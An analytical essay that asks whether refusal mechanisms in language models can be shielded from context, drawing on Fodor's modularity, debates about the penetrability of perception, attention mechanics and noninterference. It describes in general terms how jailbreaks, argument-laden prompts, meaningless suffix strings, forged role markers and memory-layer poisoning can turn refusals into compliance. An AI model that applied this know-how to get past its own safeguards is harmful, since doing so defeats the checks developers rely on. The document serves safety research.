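# Can safety-critical computations inside language models be informationally encapsulated?

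## Modules, encapsulation and the parts of a language model

In philosophy of mind, a process is informationally encapsulated when it can use only its own inputs and its own stored information. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, and the line whose arrowheads point inward looks longer than the line whose arrowheads point outward. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and found that they are equal, so the part of the visual system that estimates their length does not use what the viewer has just learned.

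A similar question arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Sometimes a model complies anyway when the user adds other text, such as a claim to be a safety researcher or a long argument that refusing would be wrong. If the computation behind a refusal worked like the estimate of length in the illusion, the model would still refuse whatever arguments the prompt contained, even if it could restate them and find no fault in them. Whether this is possible may depend on the computation: recognising harm, deciding to refuse, representing what is true and what is right, or running the monitors that developers add to watch for trouble. For each of these, "context" means all the text the model is given except the request or content being judged.

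### Fodor's modules

The concept comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, which described the mind as partly made up of specialised systems, or modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists Fodor's nine criteria. A module handles a restricted subject matter and operates whether or not the person wants it to. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. It is fast and informationally encapsulated, and its outputs are "shallow", meaning that they are fairly general and require little computation. It has a fixed neural architecture, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order. To count as a module, a system needs only most of these features, to an appreciable degree, but Fodor treated encapsulation as more or less essential. Encapsulation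 also helps to explain several of the other features. A system that uses little information can finish quickly, and one that is insensitive to a person's wishes will run regardless of them.

Fodor's example was a parser, the system that works out the structure of a heard sentence. A parser contains a grammar of its language. It infers what type of sentence the speaker meant to produce using only that grammar and the sounds of the utterance, so it can't draw on the listener's opinion of the speaker. An encapsulated system can therefore hold a good deal of knowledge, which Fodor called its proprietary database, but it has no access to the rest of the person's knowledge.

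The definition of encapsulation depends on what counts as an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that information a system fetches while it works does not count, because otherwise every system would be encapsulated by definition. Similarly, the whole prompt is an input to a language model, but that does not make all of it an input to the judgement that a particular request is harmful. For that judgement, the rest of the prompt is information held elsewhere. The request and the rest of the prompt can be hard to separate, because a user can put a request and an argument for granting it in one sentence, and the experimenter then has to decide which words belong to the request.

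Fodor applied the concept to perception and language. He thought the central systems that form beliefs and plans could not be encapsulated, because anything a person knows may bear on what to believe. Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, stresses that Fodor's modules were much smaller than a whole sense, with many inside a single sense, each with its own restricted store of information.

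Encapsulation keeps perception quick and stops our wishes from changing what we see. Fodor also hoped that it would give scientists with rival theories a shared set of observations. But it also prevents knowledge from correcting perceptual errors, as the illusion shows. Likewise, if a model's refusals depend on an encapsulated judgement of harm, false stories can't change that judgement, but true explanations can't correct it when it is wrong.

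### Impenetrability, inaccessibility and weaker kinds of encapsulation

Several properties are easy to confuse with encapsulation. The closest is what the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls cognitive impenetrability. In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, he describes a system as cognitively penetrable if the function it computes is sensitive, "in a semantically coherent way", to the person's goals and beliefs. Solving a crossword is penetrable in this sense because when people get new information, their answers change in a way that makes sense given that information.

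The requirement of semantic coherence excludes accidental effects. Clarke gives the case of Betty, whose belief that she will fail an exam brings on a migraine, which makes her see flashing lights. Her belief has altered her vision, but this is not penetration because exams have nothing to do with flashing lights. Similarly, an argument that persuades a language model to treat a request as harmless would be a case of penetration, but a meaningless string of characters that happened to have the same effect would not. The string would still show that text outside the request can disturb the model's judgement.

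An impenetrable system need only be closed to the person's beliefs and goals, while an encapsulated system must be closed to every source outside itself. Encapsulation therefore implies impenetrability, but not the reverse. The standard example is the McGurk effect, in which people who hear "ba" while watching lips form "ga" report hearing "da". What they see affects what they hear, without any belief interfering. Speech perception might therefore be impenetrable without being encapsulated, though a defender of Fodor can answer that the speech module takes inputs from both eyes and ears.

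Inaccessibility restricts the information that leaves a system, whereas encapsulation restricts what enters it. A system is inaccessible when the rest of the mind cannot get at its intermediate steps, as when a listener grasps what someone said but is unaware of the stages of processing that led there. A system can have either property without the other. A refusal process might be unaffected by any argument even though the model could report accurately on each of its steps, or it might be sensitive to every argument while the model could not report how it works.

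The philosopher Peter Carruthers weakened the restriction on what information a system can take in. Fodor's version, which Carruthers calls narrow-scope encapsulation, allows no outside information. Wide-scope encapsulation allows some outside information but not all of it. By Fodor's standard, a system with only this weaker property is not encapsulated, so some philosophers find the term misleading. The weaker property may still be useful for safety. For example, a system that judges harm could use the developer's instructions but ignore whatever users assert about themselves.

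Other writers dropped encapsulation and kept only functional specialisation, where some parts of a system matter much more for one kind of task than for others. Stokes and Bergeron (2015), in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, object that this strips modularity of most of its explanatory power. The looser usage is common in AI research. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, describes the circuits behind refusal as "modular" because researchers can locate them and then suppress or amplify them. That is good evidence that the mechanism is separable, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism is encapsulated, meaning that context can't get into it while it runs.

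### Changes in the moment and changes through learning

In *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, McCauley and Henrich (2006) distinguish synchronic penetration, where a new belief or experience changes what someone sees within seconds, from diachronic penetration, where the change emerges only after weeks or more. They knew of no evidence that the Müller-Lyer illusion is synchronically penetrable. To argue that it is diachronically penetrable, they relied on a 1966 study of seventeen cultures, in some of which most people were virtually immune to the illusion. The difference seemed to stem from visual experience in the first two decades of life. A popular explanation was that people who grow up among right-angled walls and corners learn to see the illusion's arrowheads as corners in depth.

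Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this account is almost certainly false. The illusion occurs in non-human animals, in senses other than sight, and in people born blind who later gain their sight, and an origin in carpentry explains none of these cases. They also find the cross-cultural data inconsistent. For instance, in fieldwork published in 1905, two forest peoples of India showed a stronger illusion than English subjects did. Both sides of this dispute can accept that adults still see the illusion after they learn the truth about the figure.

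For a language model, prompting corresponds to the synchronic case and fine-tuning to the diachronic one. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, while prompting leaves them unchanged. McCauley and Henrich admit that there is no sharp boundary between the two cases in people, and that no one has said how to classify an effect that takes a day. In language models the boundary is sharp because the weights have either changed or not, so even a conversation of a thousand messages counts as prompting.

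A refusal could therefore resist every prompt and still fail after a little training. *EvalSafetyGap* cites experiments in which a small amount of harmful fine-tuning greatly changed the behaviour of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. These results do not count against encapsulation in the sense used here, which concerns only the information a process can use while it runs. Not everyone uses the term this narrowly. Stokes and Bergeron would count a slow effect of belief on perception against encapsulation just as much as a fast one.

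### The dispute over top-down effects on vision

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether beliefs and desires affect perception. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children exaggerated more than rich ones. According to Pylyshyn, some 300 experiments followed within a decade, in a movement known as the New Look. It faded when critics found flaws in its methods, but revived in the 1990s. Newer studies have found that people wearing a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper, and that people judge a banana in a greyscale photograph to be slightly yellow. Some of the more persuasive cases come from speech. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange, which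 suggests that the meaning of the sentence affects the sound they hear.

In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that thought alters vision, and argued that none gives compelling evidence that it does. They say these studies fall into a few recurring pitfalls, most of which they illustrate with follow-up experiments.

A change in judgement can be mistaken for a change in perception. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. When other researchers repeated the experiment, the effect appeared if they asked how far away the target felt, taking non-visual factors into account, but not if they asked how far away it looked. The backpack effect arose because many subjects had guessed what the experimenters hoped to find. When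 subjects were given a cover story, that the pack held monitoring equipment, wearing it no longer raised their estimates of the hills' steepness. The coin effect involved memory, since later studies could reproduce it only when subjects judged the sizes after the coins were out of sight.

Attention accounts for some of the rest. A person can flip a Necker cube, the line drawing of a transparent box, between its two interpretations at will by attending to different corners. Philosophers have cited this as thought controlling vision, but Firestone and Scholl compare it to moving one's eyes or turning off the light, which changes the input to vision without changing how vision processes it.

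Firestone and Scholl used an argument from art history to test a report that people who dwell on their own unethical acts see a room as darker. An eye defect that stretched El Greco's view of the world can't explain why he painted elongated figures, as critics once supposed, because he would have seen his canvas stretched as well and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning by having subjects match grey patches to the room instead of using a numerical scale. If everything really looked darker, the patches would too, and the effect should have vanished. The effect remained, so it cannot lie in how the room looked.

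Researchers disagree about how far this goes. Firestone and Scholl concede that few case studies support the attention pitfall, and for many of the effects they list, they suggest an alternative explanation without testing it. Stokes and Bergeron maintain that some cases are genuine. They cite an experiment in which subjects matched a Black man's face to a darker shade than an equally bright face of a white man, even when the faces were line drawings without shading. Firestone and Scholl had responded to the original photographs by blurring them until most observers took the faces to be of the same race. The Black man's face still looked darker, so features of the image itself could produce the effect. They have at least shown that a change in what people report does not establish that their perception changed.

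Clarke argues instead that the two sides need not disagree. Suppose that perception is a chain of modules, each passing its output to the next. A belief or a mental image might alter one module's output before it reaches the next, acting, as Clarke puts it, "at the joints". Perception as a whole would then be cognitively penetrated, in a way that makes sense given the content of the belief. Each module would still interpret its input using its own fixed database, and so would remain fully encapsulated.

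Clarke's evidence comes from mental imagery. In one experiment, subjects saw twelve dots from a grid of 25 positions, then another twelve, and had to say which position had stayed empty. They did well if the second set followed within 50 milliseconds, while the first was still visible to them, and badly at 100 milliseconds. But when the gap was at least a second and a half and they were told to imagine the first dots still in place, they did almost as well as if they had seen all 24 at once. Clarke takes this to mean that the deliberately formed image became part of the input to a later visual process without changing the process itself.

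Shielding a safety-critical step inside a language model does not guarantee that the model's answer is shielded. Pylyshyn's account of vision met a similar objection. He claimed impenetrability only for "early vision" and allowed cognition to act before it, through attention, and after it, through the evaluation of its output. *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), a commentary published with his article, replied that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that mattered to most of the theories he was attacking.

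### Input, process and use of output

The dispute yields a test for any case in which context seems to have affected a computation. We ask whether the context changed the input to the process, the process itself, or the use of its output. Only a change to the process itself counts against encapsulation. The table applies the test to vision and to a model that judges whether a request is harmful.

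| What the influence changed | In vision | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A person attends to another corner of the Necker cube | A user rewords the request so that its harmful part is no longer explicit |
| The process | Knowing that bananas are yellow makes a grey one look yellow, if the effect is real | The wording stays the same, but a story around it makes the model represent the request as harmless |
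| The use of the output | A thrower sees the target as before and concludes that it must be farther away | The model represents the request as harmful and complies anyway |

All three can lead to the same harmful answer, but they need different remedies. Shielding the judgement of harm better won't help if that judgement is already correct and the model doesn't use it. Clarke's argument also requires naming the process first, because a change at the joint between two modules is a change of input to the second module but a change of process for the whole chain.

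Two studies of models that take images as well as text show how hard the test is to apply using only a model's answers. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) made 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, and collected 460,800 answers from two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent for the other figures. It gave the illusory answer 87% to 89% of the time when the question first stated the truth and then asked how the figure looked. These answers tended to switch sides when Watanabe reversed the arrowheads or their equivalent, so a fixed preference for one side cannot explain them.

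This looks much like the human case, but for some figures the models also reported the illusion in control drawings that lacked the elements that cause it. For example, they said a triangle was visible where nothing in the drawing would suggest one to a person. Watanabe concludes that the data cannot show whether the illusion arises in the models' image processing or the models have just learned to describe famous figures as people do.

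*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a plainer case of the habit. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 92% of questions about classic illusions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 4% when the researchers altered the images to reverse the correct answer. On matched images without the illusion, accuracy fell much less, from 97% to 52%. GPT-5 was apparently recalling the textbook answer and making little use of the image. An answer that never changes may therefore come from a process that is closed to context or from a stock response that is barely connected to the input. Similarly, a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" is consistent but does little to assess harm. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers look at what happens inside the model.

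### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, explains that the stream holds the representation the model uses to choose the next token, so editing the stream changes what the model does. The numbers in the stream at a given layer and position are the model's activations.

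Each layer has two kinds of component, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. In the standard design, context can therefore affect the processing of a request only through attention.

Clarke's modules have a rough counterpart in language models. Each component of a transformer (the type of network that nearly all language models use) applies fixed weights to its input from the residual stream, and one could call those weights its proprietary database. By that standard, every component of every transformer is encapsulated. This kind of encapsulation doesn't help safety, because a component's input may already be mixed with context. The useful question is whether the whole route from the request to the refusal is encapsulated.

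Chatbots use a chat template, in which special tokens mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. The assistant-start tokens, which follow the message and introduce the reply, are the same for every request, so any difference in their activations between two requests must have come from earlier text through attention. This makes them a convenient place to measure what information the model has extracted from a request before it writes its first word.

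Language models learn to refuse mainly through safety training, a later stage in which developers reward or demonstrate refusals of harmful requests. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes an external system of checks, says that this training writes refusal into the weights and that adversarial prompts routinely get round it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. It may work at any of the three points in the test above, and its success alone is not enough to tell which.

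### Finding a direction and testing it

Much of the evidence about refusals rests on one simple technique. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token position. They average each set and subtract. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) computes this difference of means at each layer and at each position after the user's instruction:

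$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations along which the two sets differ. If activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

A direction that separates two sets of requests may still play no part in the model's behaviour, so researchers intervene on it. In steering they add the direction to the activations, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

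$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) uses this operation to induce refusal, with a direction taken from the last token of the template that follows the instruction. In ablation they remove whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length one:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

With the numbers above, steering at strength one changes an activation of (4, 5) to (6, 5), and ablation changes it to (0, 5). Both leave the second number unchanged. The method is attractive because it alters one feature without changing the rest of the representation.

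Studies differ in where they intervene. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds the direction at a single layer but ablates it at every layer and token position. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* removes it at only one layer. By that layer, the stream contains the original token vectors and the output of two kinds of component from every earlier layer, so an edit at the input to layer 10 intercepts 21 contributions. Such an edit can show that the direction matters, but not which components produced it.

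Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to test whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation removes the direction to test whether it is necessary. Both tests need a control, because any disturbance of the activations may alter the output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of why models sometimes depart from their usual way of responding, ablated a fitted direction and, as a control, a random one. Ablating the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. Ablating the fitted direction removed most of the behaviour, though not all of it.

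Once researchers have found a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, they can apply the three-way test to the model's activations. They hold a harmful request fixed, vary the context, and check whether the activation still lies towards the harmful end of the direction. If it moves towards the harmless end, context has affected the recognition of harm. If it doesn't move and the model complies anyway, context has affected a later step.

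The direction's meaning is the weak point, because a difference of means picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets. *VIAS* notes that different values can yield nearly the same vector. Harmful requests are mostly the same requests that a model refuses, so the subtraction alone cannot show whether the resulting direction represents harm, the decision to refuse, or a blend of the two.

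## How context reaches the computations of a transformer

In a standard transformer, context reaches the processing of a request only through attention. Tracing attention therefore shows which computations a piece of text could affect and which it cannot.

Much of the work on this comes from computer security, where researchers sort text by its source. They treat text from the developer as trusted and text from anyone who might be an attacker, such as the writer of a web page that the model fetches, as untrusted. They disagree about whether the user's text is trusted. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), counts the user's request as trusted, while *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) counts it as untrusted. Both papers deal with prompt injection, in which a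 model follows text inside data, such as a command hidden in a web page, as if it were an instruction.

### The attention sum

To update a token position, an attention layer compares that position's query vector with the key vector of every position it may read, including itself. The layer turns these scores into weights that are all positive and add up to one. It then multiplies each position's value vector by that position's weight and adds the results.

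For a refusal, the position to watch is the last of the assistant-start tokens, where the model chooses the first word of its reply. Pant and colleagues split the sum at such a position into a trusted and an untrusted part:

$$\tilde{h}_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j$$

The reply begins at position c, and h_j is the layer's input activation at position j. The fixed matrix W_V turns that activation into a value, and α is the weight that position c gives to position j. T and U are the sets of trusted and untrusted positions.

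Suppose that each value is a single number, and that a positive total favours refusal while a negative total favours compliance. The trusted text has a value of +1 and a weight of 0.8, and the untrusted text has a value of −5 and a weight of 0.2:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.2$$

The untrusted text receives only a fifth of the attention, but it reverses the sign of the sum. At these weights, any untrusted value below −4 is enough. If the untrusted weight were 0.01, the value would have to be below −99. The standard design rescales each vector before the attention step, which limits how large a value can get, so a passage with a negligible weight may not be able to reverse the sign. But a long passage can receive more weight. If every token received equal attention, 900 untrusted tokens alongside 100 trusted ones would receive 90% of it.

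The labels in this sum record who wrote each token, not what its activation contains. The assistant-start tokens come from the developer's template, but after the first attention layer their activations carry information from the user's message. The "trusted" part of the sum may therefore bring in untrusted content in later layers. A developer can tell the model in words which parts of the prompt to trust, but as *AgentSecBench* points out, the model still computes its next token from both the trusted and untrusted parts.

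### What a prompt cannot change

A prompt can't change a model's weights, which correspond to the database in Fodor's modules. But Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that context can have the same effect as changing the weights. If some context is removed, a slight change to a transformer block's MLP weights can reproduce exactly the output the block gave for a token with that context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the proof to the block design that developers use and to other token positions.

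In the toy example, suppose that the MLP multiplies the output of attention by a weight of 3. With the untrusted text in the prompt, the result is 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6. Without it, the trusted text receives all the attention, the output of attention is 1, and the MLP would need a weight of −0.6 to give the same result. In a real model, the equivalent change to the weights is a rank-one matrix, which alters how the MLP treats one direction of its input and does not affect orthogonal directions. Prompting still differs from fine-tuning, because the model's actual weights stay the same, and the equivalent change varies from token to token and disappears when the prompt is removed.

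In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) removed that distinction by building research models, of up to 3 billion parameters, that keep training on next-token prediction as they read a prompt. After each batch of about a thousand tokens, the model updates MLP weights in the last quarter of its blocks, so reading a long prompt also fine-tunes the model. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed during reading, to preserve what the model learned earlier.

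The other protection comes from causal masking. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the mask sets its weight on every later position to zero. Later text in the prompt therefore cannot alter the activations at an earlier token in any layer. Companies rely on this to save computation. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, from the documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes how a server stores the keys and values of a prompt's opening and reuses them for any other prompt with the same opening. According to the documentation, this "won't change model outputs", which would be false if later text could affect the stored keys and values.

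Causal masking is a partial form of encapsulation. If a user makes a harmful request and then argues for it, the argument cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens, or any assessment of harm computed there. Text before the request, such as a story, can still change both.

The reply has no such protection because it comes after both the request and the argument, and attention draws on both. The model may represent the request as harmful at the request's tokens and still begin its reply from a sum that the argument dominates. The argument then changes how the output of the judgement at those tokens is used, which counts as changing the process if the process is the whole route from request to refusal, as with Clarke's chain of modules. Each word of the reply then becomes context for later words.

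Many recent models also depart from this picture of attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026. Only 24 of its 93 layers attend to individual earlier tokens, and each of those reads at most 2,048 positions at a time, which a learned component selects. The other 69 use a running memory. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists many other current models that combine running memories, short attention windows or selective attention with layers that can read the whole prompt. A limited window can exclude text based on its distance, but not its source. A learned selector doesn't guarantee that text from a particular source is excluded either, because its choice depends on what the text contains.

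The running memory in Kimi K3.1 Pro has a fixed size. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with the same kind of layer, the layer looks up what the memory holds for each new token, compares it with the new value and writes the difference into the memory, while older information fades. Later text still can't change the activations at earlier tokens, but it can change the memory that carries information about them to the reply. An early instruction may therefore be intact at its own position but only weakly represented in the memory by the time the reply begins. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that a related kind of memory layer lost earlier information when certain text followed it, while the ordinary transformers in the study resisted this effect.

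### Noninterference

Computer security has a strict form of encapsulation called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains that one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second sees afterwards. The test deletes, or "purges", all of the first party's actions from the record and runs the machine again. If the second party could see any difference, the system is not secure.

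For a refusal, the test is to delete the context and keep the request. Let R(c, q) be the probability that the model refuses request q when context c accompanies it, and let ∅ stand for no context. The refusal is free of interference if

$$R(c, q) = R(\varnothing, q) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } q$$

The condition uses probabilities because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can differ without any interference. It applies to meaningless strings as well as arguments, so it is stricter than Pylyshyn's cognitive impenetrability, which concerns only influences that make sense given their content. It also has to hold for every possible context, so a thousand contexts that leave the refusal unchanged are evidence for it but not proof.

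The structure of some systems makes it possible to prove that one part cannot affect another. Rushby sets out Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which replaces a condition on every sequence of actions with conditions on single steps. If no step lets one party's actions affect what the other can see, then no sequence of steps can either. A similar proof, with layers in place of steps, shows that causal masking protects earlier tokens from later text. A token's vector starts out independent of later text, and each layer adds information only from that position and earlier ones, so the vector is still independent at the last layer. The same argument cannot show that the reply is independent of the context, because it fails at the first attention layer, where the attention weights on the context are above zero.

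Noninterference is too strict for many purposes. For example, an agent that summarises a web page has to let the page affect the summary. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, concludes that the property is too strong for useful agents and instead compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Dongol used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, to establish which agent designs meet this standard. Strict noninterference theorems exist for agents, but they concern the program around the model. For instance, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) mentions FIDES, whose theorem covers one fixed loop of agent steps.

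Rushby was mainly interested in policies that let information through only under certain conditions. For example, in a device that encrypts messages, the body of a message may reach the network only through the encryption unit. The address, which the network has to read, may reach it only through a bypass. The incoming side influences the outgoing side only through these two routes. This is close to wide-scope encapsulation.

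### Semantic-faithful control

Pant and colleagues also look for something weaker than noninterference, since a model that ignored the user's input could not answer questions. They single out a model's control decisions: whether to refuse, whether to use a tool, which policy to apply and whether to write to memory. Semantic-faithful control is the property that these decisions depend on what the untrusted text means and not on how the writer encoded it. In symbols, s is the trusted text, u and u′ are two untrusted texts with the same task-relevant meaning, and D gives the probabilities of the model's control decisions:

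$$u \equiv_{\text{sem}} u' \implies D(s, u) = D(s, u')$$

A model with this property can refuse a harmful request and grant a harmless one. But if it refuses a request in plain English, it must be just as likely to refuse the same request when it is written in an unusual character encoding or followed by a meaningless string.

Their inseparability theorem states that no mechanism inside a standard transformer can guarantee this property. They compare transformers to computers that store programs and data in the same memory, where attackers learned to write data that the machine would run as a program. The theorem does not cover architectures with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that structurally blocks untrusted positions, or a policy engine that makes the decision outside the model.

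### The proof and its gaps

The proof begins with provenance, meaning the source of a piece of text. Suppose that an ideal guesser sees activations, half from trusted text and half from untrusted text, and has to say which is which. Its rate of error is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of activations, equal to 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The guesser can be perfect only if there is no overlap at all.

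The vectors that enter the first layer for developer and attacker text are certain to overlap, because a word such as "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts, the developers' standing instructions to a model, with 50,000 user messages. They found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on how the model divided text into tokens. By the later layers, however, an activation also reflects the word's position and the text before it, so the model does not have to identify a word's source from the word alone. For these activations, overlap is an assumption of the proof.

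To support this claim, Pant and colleagues compared activations for 300 system prompts and 300 user texts in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The distance between the two sets, measured by a statistic that is zero for identical distributions, rose from 0.61 at the first layer measured to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. They conclude that the sets overlap substantially throughout, but the scores don't establish this, because two distributions with no points in common can have the same scores. The two sets also differed in subject and style, so the scores don't isolate how well the model tracks the source of a text.

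Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found better evidence in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles, including the user and tool output. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell the roles apart. Since the text was the same in each role, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The probes worked well on a normal conversation, giving the model's own reasoning an average reasoning score of 85%, and the user's words and the model's answers 5% or less.

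The probes failed when a text's style did not match its markers. In four models, text from real users scored 76% to 88% as user text even inside the markers for tool output, and never more than 20% as tool output. The reasoning in the test conversation still scored 85% as reasoning after the researchers marked all of it as the user's. So these models represent a text's style and its official source in much the same way, which makes the assumption of overlap more plausible. It does not prove the assumption, because a linear probe detects only one pattern in the activations, and the true source could be present in a form that the probe misses.

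Pant and colleagues argue that attackers can forge markers by typing them, because markers are ordinary members of the vocabulary. Whether this works depends on the software around the model. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) covers only models that people host themselves, and leaves out hosted services that reject the reserved strings in user text. If attackers could not forge markers, everything after the marker for tool output would be known to come from a tool, but the model would still have to act on that information.

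The next step of the proof concerns the attention sum. If the position where the reply begins gives untrusted text any weight, that text enters a computation on which the control decision depends. This is clearly true of standard transformers, but text can enter a computation without changing its result. In the toy example, both values were single numbers, so the sum had to mix them. Suppose instead that each value has two numbers, and that trusted text affects only the first and untrusted text only the second. The sum is then (0.8, −1), and untrusted text does not affect a refusal that depends only on the first number. Pant and colleagues exclude such arrangements by assumption when they argue that disturbed activations change behaviour, but they state that the main theorem does not need the assumption.

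The last step concerns training. A request has unlimited variants with the same meaning, but training can include only finitely many, and good behaviour on those does not logically settle what the model will do on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that the model's decision on some untrained variant will differ from its decision on a trained one. But their premises show only that the decisions are not guaranteed to match. A network that has learned addition from a million sums has also seen a finite sample of an infinite set, which doesn't imply that it will get any new sum wrong, even though it can't prove that the network will get the next one right.

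The argument does show that in a standard transformer, neither the architecture nor success on a finite set of examples can guarantee that a refusal will survive every rewording. A developer who wants that guarantee needs a different architecture or an analysis of the trained weights. The argument isn't needed to show that existing models violate semantic-faithful control, because experiments are enough. Pant and colleagues cite published cases in which a meaningless string after a harmful request turned a refusal into compliance.

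The error formula also gives little information about how often this happens. If TV were 0.999998, the ideal guesser would still make errors, but only one in a million. Even a low error rate would not make a model safe, because the formula gives an average and an attacker looks for the exceptions. Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both models refused every time. The injected text changed the length and phrasing of some answers, which the researchers acknowledge is not a change in the decision to refuse.

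A model could also satisfy semantic-faithful control and give way to any argument. An argument for granting a request adds meaning to the prompt, and the property lets meaning affect the decision. It forbids roughly what Pylyshyn's cognitive impenetrability leaves alone, and permits what impenetrability forbids:

| Property of the refusal | May a meaningless string change it? | May an argument change it? |
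|---|---|---|
| Noninterference from context | No | No |
| Cognitive impenetrability | Yes | No |
| Semantic-faithful control | No | Yes |

The theorem holds for any definition of "same meaning" that treats at least two different texts as equivalent. A developer could therefore treat a request with an argument attached as equivalent to the request alone, and semantic-faithful control would rule out persuasion too. But the developer would have to decide which additions to a request are only persuasion and which are facts that should change the answer.

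## Specialisation in language models and why it is not encapsulation

Nothing in the standard transformer design shields a refusal from context, but training might still produce a part that is unaffected by it. Training does produce specialised parts, but a part can handle a restricted subject matter and still be open to outside information.

### Neurons that matter for one kind of task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for specialisation among neurons, the units inside an MLP that each compute a single number. It tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks fell into four domains, each matched to a network in the human brain: language (mostly grammar), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

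Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed slightly but had different answers. In a grammar task, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". To find the neurons responsible, one could copy each neuron's activation from one prompt to the other and see whether the answer changed. But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each, so Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates all of these effects at once:

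$$a_i = (z_i - z'_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here z_i is the activation of neuron i on the original prompt, and z′_i is its activation on the altered one. L is the strength of the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one, and the derivative is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and L rises by 0.4 per unit of activation. The neuron's score is then 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that responded just as differently to the two nouns but had no effect on the choice of verb would score zero.

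For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set had 1,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 230, and two in different domains about 60.

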